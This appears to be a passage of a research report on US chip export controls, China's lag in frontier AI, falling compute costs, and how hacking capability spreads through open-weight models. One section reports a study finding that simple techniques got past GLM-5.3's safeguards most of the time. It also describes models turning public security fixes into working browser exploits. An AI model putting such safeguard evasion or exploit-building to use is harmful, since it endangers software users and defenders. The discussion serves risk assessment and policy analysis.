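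Differences in funding and revenue also contribute to the gap. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, according to Huxiu. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Without any export controls, Chinese companies would still buy far fewer chips than American ones.

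Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the gap at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling units on its roofs and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were probably inside from Huawei's estimated chip sales four months before each building opened.

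Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together match 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The central estimate is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

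A comparison of single sites matters mainly for pretraining, and it exaggerates the national gap.

### Should the lag be longer?

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example (threefold from methods and fourfold from chips), and the leader has R times the follower's compute, then

lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln 12.

An eightfold gap implies a lag of ten months, and a sevenfold gap implies 9.4 months. The observed lag is five to eight months, so only the difference between that and nine or ten months needs another explanation.

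Azhar and Petrovic reach a much more dramatic conclusion, that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They assumed that half of China's compute was serving users, which left Chinese developers with about as much for training at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models would have been at least two years behind American ones. They were six to eight months behind, and Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

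This calculation holds training methods constant, so it credits Chinese developers with improvements that American developers also made after 2023. It also subtracts the chips that serve users from China's total, but compares the rest with American compute from a time when American companies used nearly all of it for training. By 2025, American companies also had hundreds of millions of users to serve.

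If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lag of six to eight months amounts to a 3.5- to 5.2-fold gap in effective compute. If the gap in chips is eightfold, Chinese developers are then only 1.5 to 2.3 times as efficient as their American rivals. Distillation, which Epoch AI guesses gives a three- to fivefold gain, could account for all of that advantage. And if methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now thinks likely, an eightfold gap in chips implies a lag of under seven months, which leaves almost no efficiency advantage to explain.

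Chinese developers have made their models more efficient. DeepSeek's method of compressing the data a model stores for attention, published in May 2024, spread to Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group, partly because most Chinese companies publish their methods, though American companies can read the same papers.

Some of the compute that seems to be missing may also have been smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Trade records offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

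Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of their AI compute, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese firm Hutong Research cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If a third of the chips inside China were smuggled, controls that stopped both smuggling and overseas rentals would have left Chinese developers with a little under half of their compute. By the formula above, that would have added three to four months to the lag.

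The short lag is therefore poor evidence that chips don't matter, and better evidence that the controls leaked.

### V4, LongCat and K3

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a single Chinese model grew little at first, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's V3 in late 2024 to about 4.2 × 10²⁴ each for V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking a year later. GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Yet K2 Thinking scored nearly six points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with almost the same compute.

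DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Huawei didn't specify which stage, so it could have been pretraining or only the later, less demanding stages.

The only figure for how many Huawei chips DeepSeek has is 16,000, from Liang's leaked talk. By Liang's four-to-one ratio, they match about 10,000 H100s, or an eighth of Horinger. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, mostly with the smaller V4 Flash, at a time when DeepSeek's paying customers needed 3 to 10 trillion. That would have left some capacity for reinforcement learning, but the surge in demand that autumn has probably used it up.

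None of this shows that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips, and it still seems to reserve its Nvidia chips for pretraining. This fits a forecast in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least several years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

**LongCat 2.0.** Meituan's model is the best evidence that a large pretraining run on Chinese chips is possible. It uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and Meituan says it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham's estimate is therefore

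6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or three times as much as V3. Meituan says the run finished without having to go back to an earlier saved version, which suggests that its engineers had the hardware under control.

Cunningham estimates that training LongCat took 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 accelerators, while pretraining DeepSeek's V3 took 111,000. By that estimate, each Chinese chip did about a fifth as much work per day as one of DeepSeek's H800s. Meituan also designed the model around its chips' small memory. In outside tests, LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. China can do large training runs on its own chips, but LongCat doesn't prove that it can build a frontier model on them.

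Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, came much closer to the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure and estimated the pretraining compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is seven times as much as DeepSeek used for V3 19 months earlier. The historical trend of fourfold growth a year would have produced a ninefold increase over that period, so Moonshot nearly kept up with it.

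K3 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without compute, since Moonshot got close to the frontier with a much larger training run than any it had done before. But Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, scored eight points lower than K3, even though Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 20 times as much as K3's pretraining. A large compute budget doesn't guarantee a good model, and a year of better methods can make up for a large difference in compute.

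### How did the predictions of early 2025 turn out?

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity will make Chinese developers more efficient and close the lag | The lag stayed at roughly five to eight months, and copying may explain any extra efficiency | Not shown |
| Lost sales will make Huawei a strong competitor | Huawei won customers in China, but its output is about a 25th of Nvidia's | Partly right |
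| Developers will put savings into larger models | Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 | Right so far |
| The lag will grow in 2026 as the controls bite | It held steady or shrank until at least July | Wrong so far |
| Controls will only buy time, and hurt deployment most | Good models spread widely, and DeepSeek rationed its free users | Mostly right |

Whether the prediction about Huawei has held depends on which estimate of Nvidia's market share is used. Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero by October 2025, but Wang estimates 55 per cent for the whole year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's output. The controls have brought Huawei customers, but it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

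Supporters can reasonably blame the failed prediction for 2026 on the chips Chinese developers could still buy or rent, but that explanation leaves the "not yet" argument unconfirmed. McGuire, who expected the chip shortage to worsen over time, warned in December 2025 that H200 sales would help Chinese laboratories close the gap.

One piece of evidence against the prediction about deployment is that China was not short of AI services. Azhar and Petrovic estimated that Chinese services processed 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. The official Chinese figure for March is less than half that estimate, which would still put the two sides about level. Small models can produce tokens with little compute, so these totals don't show that the two sides did equal amounts of useful work.

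Several forecasts from individual authors have also held up. Hampton's *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (2025) argued ten days before R1's release that better efficiency could let Chinese laboratories reach significant capabilities despite the controls. Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that year that the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China had some merit, but that DeepSeek had not shown that developers could do without huge numbers of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explained that both could be true because controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run.

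The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* made the most precise forecast, that China would be three to six months behind despite a fivefold gap in compute. The lag was about right. In the paper's scenario, China also starts to combine its chips in one national project in 2026, but Huxiu describes the opposite, with even a food delivery company training its own models.

### The November 2026 rule as a test

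The rule on rented chips closes one of the main ways around the controls, so its effects could provide the evidence that was missing in 2026. Two days after the announcement, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its target for new data centres. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

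Executives whose models are late have a reason to blame Washington, but lenders and suppliers are also changing their plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Replacement chips will be hard to find quickly. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

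Before the rule, the think tank IFP had projected that Chinese companies' overseas compute would grow from the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, when it would be about a third of their total. If they lost all of it and replaced none, they would fall only two months further behind, according to the formula above. A start-up that rents three-quarters of its chips would fall almost seven months further behind if it lost them. Ho considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most exposed for this reason, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have more chips of their own.

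The different views of the controls lead to different expectations for 2027:

- **Compute is the binding constraint.** The lag grows in the second half of the year, most of all for companies that rent. Anthropic, which supports this view, has described one future for 2028 in which the US keeps its lead and another in which China catches up using American compute. It thinks tight controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to Huxiu.
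- **Scarcity drives efficiency.** The lag stays near five months. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and says the industry is making fast progress.
- **Controls buy time.** The lag grows by a few months and then shrinks as Chinese factories increase their output. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but was less sure about what would follow.

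The trend that scaling01 fitted in July, well before the rule, can serve as a baseline. It projects that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. If none has done so by the summer, Chinese progress has slowed. If a model reaches that score in February, it will provide little evidence about the rule's effect, because the developer will have done most of the training before the rule took full effect.

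An extra two months would be hard to notice in a lag that has ranged from four to 14 months, and even a clear slowdown would have several possible causes. The crackdown on distillation could by itself add five to eight months. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments could also matter, although Beijing had already withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong. Together, those chips have more than seven times the processing performance of Horinger.

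Comparing Chinese companies with each other may be more informative than measuring the national lag. If rented chips matter most, MiniMax and Moonshot should fall behind Alibaba. If access to Claude's answers matters more, Alibaba should slow down too, since Anthropic attributes far more copying to it than to any other company. DeepSeek, with a long wait for chips and relatively few alleged exchanges with Claude, should do worse than Alibaba if chips matter most and better if Claude's answers do.

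## Can chip controls keep a dangerous capability out of reach as its cost falls?

A lag of several months keeps the United States ahead, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the followers' models can already do. A lead can last indefinitely if both sides improve at the same pace. Denying a capability means keeping a rival below a fixed level of ability, such as being able to find a flaw in a web browser and write an attack that exploits it. That level gets cheaper to reach every year because of the access effect.

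### How long does a cost gap last?

Suppose a capability costs C today, somebody who wants it can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C ÷ r^t. The wait ends when that equals B, so

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln r.

If a model costs $500 million to train and a group has $5 million, the cost must fall 100-fold before the group can afford to train it. That would take 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year and 1.8 years if it falls 13-fold a year.

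Halving the group's chips, and so its B, delays the group by ln 2 ÷ ln r years, the time it takes the cost to halve. The delay is 7.6 months at r = 3 and 3.2 months at r = 13, however far the group was from the capability to begin with.

This formula holds B constant, but most developers' compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g a year, the wait is ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r × g). If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, a 100-fold gap closes in 1.9 years, compared with 4.2 years if compute stays constant. Stopping the growth therefore adds about 2.3 years to the wait, far more than halving compute once would.

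If B is already larger than C, there is no wait. Chinese developers are in that position for any capability that frontier American models had a year ago.

### How fast do costs fall?

The answer depends on which cost is falling. Better methods alone are usually estimated to cut the compute needed to train a model to a given capability threefold each year. Epoch AI also finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together, these make training about 4.5 times cheaper each year for a company that can buy chips freely. A developer limited by export controls to a fixed stock of chips gets only the threefold reduction from better methods.

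*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability, and fits a line to estimate how quickly that minimum falls. This rate is more relevant to denying a capability than the compute needed to advance the frontier, because followers can copy the leaders' methods and outputs. But a commenter on the article thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low. That seems about right, since a few unusually efficient models can make such a line very steep.

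The cost of running a model at a given level of capability is falling faster than most estimates of the fall in training costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year, ranging from 7- to 10-fold on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from Gundlach's group at MIT, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

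In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found a far slower decline. Adjusted for quality, prices only about halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper. An attacker can pick the cheapest model that works, which makes the 13-fold figure more relevant than a market average. But an attacker also needs a whole job done, and a test score is a poor guide to what that costs. Zhu's result is also fragile, because leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by about two-thirds.

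The table applies the formula to these rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | What falls at this rate | Wait to close a 100-fold gap | Added by halving the budget | Added by cutting it by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Quality-adjusted price of running a model (Zhu) | 6.3 years | 11 months | 38 months |
| 3-fold | Compute needed for training | 4.2 years | 8 months | 25 months |
| 4.5-fold | Dollars needed for training | 3.1 years | 6 months | 18 months |
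| 13-fold | Cheapest way to run a model to a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 1.8 years | 3 months | 11 months |
| 60-fold | Compute needed for training (MIRI) | 1.1 years | 2 months | 7 months |

The 13-fold figure describes the cost of running a model, though people often quote it as if it described training. The two costs can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is efficient, which makes training more expensive and every later answer cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, the ratio of training text to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The two costs also fall on different people. The developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay the running cost at every use, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out.

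Roodman and Bye found that the cost of running AI at a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the slowdown is smooth, a 100-fold cost gap closes in about a year and a half, slightly sooner than the average rate implies. Much of the controls' protection disappears in the first months, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

### What happens when someone publishes the weights

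Training even a model as modest as DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million. If that cost falls 4.5-fold a year, a person with $1,000 would have to wait almost six years to train one. Nobody does this, because they can download a better model whose weights are public and pay only to run it.

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 is the best-documented case. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. In August Z.ai finished GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026)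 reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. It also found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also assessed the model's hacking ability.

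Several organisations have measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in hacking.

- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the lag for most of 2025 as 6 to 10 months.
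- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put that model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6.
- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months, from the company Lyptus Research.
- For GLM-5.3 itself, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

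These are all close to the lag in general ability. Counting back six or seven months from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by Epoch AI's measure GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with that model. This hardly matters for keeping the capability out of reach, because GLM-5.3 can build a working attack, and that is the ability that counts.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall in four months. That is about 15-fold a year, close to the rate for ordinary tests. In a second comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is five months newer, cost 28 cents. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the figures are based on advertised prices, but they don't suggest that hacking is getting cheaper more slowly than other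 abilities.

Running the model is not the only cost of developing an attack. GLM-5.3 broke into each of six Firefox versions for about $1,000, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report first spending more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount again on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break into it. Skilled attackers can afford this work and then reuse the setup, but amateurs probably can't, at least until somebody publishes the setup.

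Developers could try to keep the dangerous capability out of a published model, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training text, but they may not be able to do so without also removing the programming ability that customers pay for. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing one. Stronger open-weight models are also likely to follow GLM-5.3. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early test results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs.

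Even a shortage of data-centre chips may not keep a dangerous capability out of users' reach for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That figure comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so it may not apply to prolonged attacks on a network.

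### Is compute a useful proxy for danger?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie argue that officials were wrong to treat a model's training compute as a measure of how dangerous it is. Besides the chip rules, their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order cited the risk of hacking and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold misses small systems built for weapons and covers large ones unrelated to weapons.

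Chip controls become less able to contain a dangerous capability as the compute it requires falls. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, about what DeepSeek used for V3. A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year, and a dangerous model can eventually be trained with less compute than the threshold.

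Gupta and Reddie would define the harm first. They propose to call an AI system weaponised if somebody deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", or if it is already clearly capable of such effects, whatever its maker intended. Regularly updated tests would show which systems qualify. This standard sensibly puts Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 in the same category. But good logistics software could also give such an advantage, so the definition might cover nearly every capable model.

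The more serious difficulty is that officials can test a model only after somebody has trained it, and if the developer then publishes the weights, a bad result comes too late. A government can restrict chips before training. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the largest spenders on compute, and Mythos Preview fits that expectation. Compute seems to be a fairly good guide to who will reach a dangerous capability first, but a bad guide to who will have it a year later. It does not help predict who will have the small military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe.

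### What are a few months worth?

Defenders of chip controls can accept most of this and still argue that a delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time. In the middle rows of the table, halving a developer's chips delays it by three to eight months, about as long as the whole measured lag in hacking. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so slowing them also delays the criminals who download those models, unless a company with more chips publishes an equally good one first.

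Pilz and colleagues define the "critical period" as the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to reckless or malicious people. They want leading developers to test for such capabilities, report their findings to governments, and use their best models to build defences. Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for defence. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out.

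Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In the Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 worked from published fixes, and its fastest attack took 12 hours, while Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. These precautions matter more for a project that finds thousands of flaws, because each fix creates another period when attackers can learn of a flaw before users are protected.

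Many organisations can't move at that speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites the argument that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang does. These organisations have to use the months for basic security that doesn't depend on knowing the particular flaw, such as separate backups and networks that stop an intruder from spreading from one machine to the rest. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risk don't so far cover open-weight ones.

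Some evidence suggests that the time was useful, or that the danger was smaller than many people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. An attack takes more than a working exploit. An attacker with a browser exploit, for example, still has to lure victims to a web page. But by the time of this follow-up, written after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software in October, Lambert was "nervous" about the earlier view. Two months is too short to settle the question, since victims often discover a break-in late.

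Software is also a favourable case, because a company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even better models would not provide an adequate defence. If no defence can be ready in time, a delay of three to eight months only postpones the harm. They want governments to look for such capabilities early and prepare ways to stop them from spreading. If a capability would spread through a published model, stopping it would mean keeping the weights private. The only American export rule on weights, which was part of the abandoned diffusion framework, exempted published models.

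## What would a real break from compute-heavy AI do to a strategy of controlling hardware?

Advanced chips are unusually easy to police. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment covered by nuclear export rules, while many stages of AI chipmaking have only one to three. Belfield wanted to base international AI rules on that concentration, but admitted the plan assumes more compute will keep producing better models.

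The assumption that frontier AI depends on compute could fail in four ways. A new method could train models with far less compute while still favouring large runs. Extra compute could stop producing useful gains in ability. Somebody could invent a kind of AI that learns from little data on modest hardware. Or the best AI could need chips quite unlike today's accelerators.

### A hundredfold efficiency gain

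If somebody found a way to train the same models with a hundredth of the compute, it would deliver about four years of progress at once, based on the usual estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year. A jump of this size is possible, since the switch from LSTMs to Transformers may have been worth even more at large scale, but nobody has found another since 2017.

A jump in efficiency would still favour the side with more chips. As Rhodium Group argued after R1's release, efficiency complements compute, and a country with eight times the chips would keep at least an eightfold lead unless the new method worked best in small runs.

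The effect would depend heavily on who found the method and whether they kept it secret. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, a hundredfold gain equals 22 months of growth. An American laboratory that kept the method secret would add those 22 months to its lead, while a Chinese laboratory with an eighth of the compute would move about a year ahead of the frontier. Either advantage would probably be brief, since methods have tended to spread within months.

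Rules with fixed thresholds would fail first. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies from the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3, 760 H100s could do 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. After a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, those operations could achieve as much as 2 × 10²⁶ do today, which is about three times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. BIS could lower the threshold by a factor of 100, but the rule would then cover single servers.

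Limits on China's total stock of chips, and on the machines that make them, would still preserve a relative lead over China. But they would not stop China from reaching a particular capability. If pretraining took a hundredth of the compute, DeepSeek's cluster could repeat V3's pretraining in 13 hours.

### Extra compute stops buying useful ability

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from cheaper computing (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold). A model's error in predicting text is

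L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no model can avoid. Both developers approach the same floor, so the leader's advantage eventually shrinks. At the start, $1,000 buys the best model available, with an error 0.85 above the floor. The gap between the two then grows to 0.20 after a little over three years, falls to 0.09 after ten and is about 0.01 after twenty. With an older scaling law the peak comes after about ten years, so the timing is very uncertain.

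China is in a far better position than the meek developer with $1,000. Export controls could slow China's convergence by denying it both more chips and better ones. If the meek developer got better methods but not better chips, its gap after ten years would be 0.16 instead of 0.09, but the gap would still close eventually.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that at the top of the range, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. This is weak evidence that returns to compute are already diminishing, because scores on any test flatten as they approach the maximum. Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of capability. OpenAI's o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o despite having nearly the same pretraining error. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to AI that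 learns through reinforcement learning, or to contests in which each side looks for the other's weak spots.

A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap between rich and poor developers closes depends on what people want from the model. If a measure has a maximum, such as the share of questions answered correctly, the gap always closes in the long run. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

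Two measures of the same skill can fall on opposite sides of that line. Suppose one agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps and another on 0.1 per cent. On a single step they succeed 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, which is hardly different. But if one mistake ruins a task, the longest task that an agent has an even chance of finishing is about

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε steps,

where ε is its error rate. The first agent can manage 69 steps and the second 693.

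This reliability improves slowly with more compute. By the same scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. An eightfold lead in compute would cut errors by 28 per cent and let the leader's agents finish tasks that are 38 per cent longer, and that advantage would never fade. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, so the 38 per cent is only an illustration.

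Some valuable uses do have a maximum level of useful performance. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no further advantage against human players. Dangerous uses may or may not have such a limit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that many developers would eventually be able to reproduce a software vulnerability reliably, but there may be no limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast the attack can be. Even a tiny lead stays valuable where only first place counts, as in a contract for the best model.

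If useful ability levelled off, followers and small companies would gain, and the owners of the largest clusters would lose. Investors would probably stop paying for ever larger training runs, and the gap in compute might shrink without any change in policy. These changes would take years and be fairly visible. Limits on training clusters would become pointless, but limits on the total number of chips would still restrict how many people a country could serve with AI.

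### AI that learns more like a brain

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who doubts that better algorithms explain much of language models' progress, expects a more drastic break. He starts from the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure. Its design has to fit in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is an undiscovered learning algorithm that is fairly simple and far more powerful than today's.

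Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software. The main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second (FLOP/s).

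Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100, is enough to match the human brain, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. A second method scales up from neural networks that imitate the retina and gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. This is some evidence that the main range is too low.

These figures are for running the AI. Training it would take very roughly as much compute as running it for 20 years, about the time a person takes to grow up. The last column uses the speed of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3.

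| Computing speed of one brain (FLOP/s) | H100s to run one copy, at peak speed | Compute for 20 years | Time on DeepSeek's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.5 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 29,000 years |

If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human childhood takes about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it takes about as much as training GPT-5. But an AI could match a child's learning with that much compute only if it had an algorithm that learns as well as a child does, and nobody has one. Carlsmith stressed that creating a system like this is a substantial further challenge.

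Byrnes is more optimistic about the hardware and considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a conservative upper limit. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run an AI able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Memory is a weak point in that estimate. He first put the information an adult brain stores at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, more than an H100 holds. Counting one byte per synapse would give at least 100,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s.

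There are better reasons than hardware to doubt that such a break will happen. Researchers have tried for decades to work out how the cortex learns, and their simulations have no practical use so far. Several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming library. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's research organisation, which by August 2026 was using more than three working days of AI agents for every day of human work. Language models may not need replacing, or they may help researchers find a replacement.

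If Byrnes is right, though, almost no control on hardware would work. He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability within two years, and thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system. Gaming cards are already everywhere, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment would come too late because the existing chips would be enough.

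### AI that needs different chips

Today's accelerators spend much of their time fetching data from memory. A brain avoids this because its synapses both store information and help compute. Chip researchers are looking for something similar in compute-in-memory, a broad group of designs that do arithmetic where the data is stored. SemiAnalysis reports that compute-in-memory was the main memory topic at IEDM, a chip conference.

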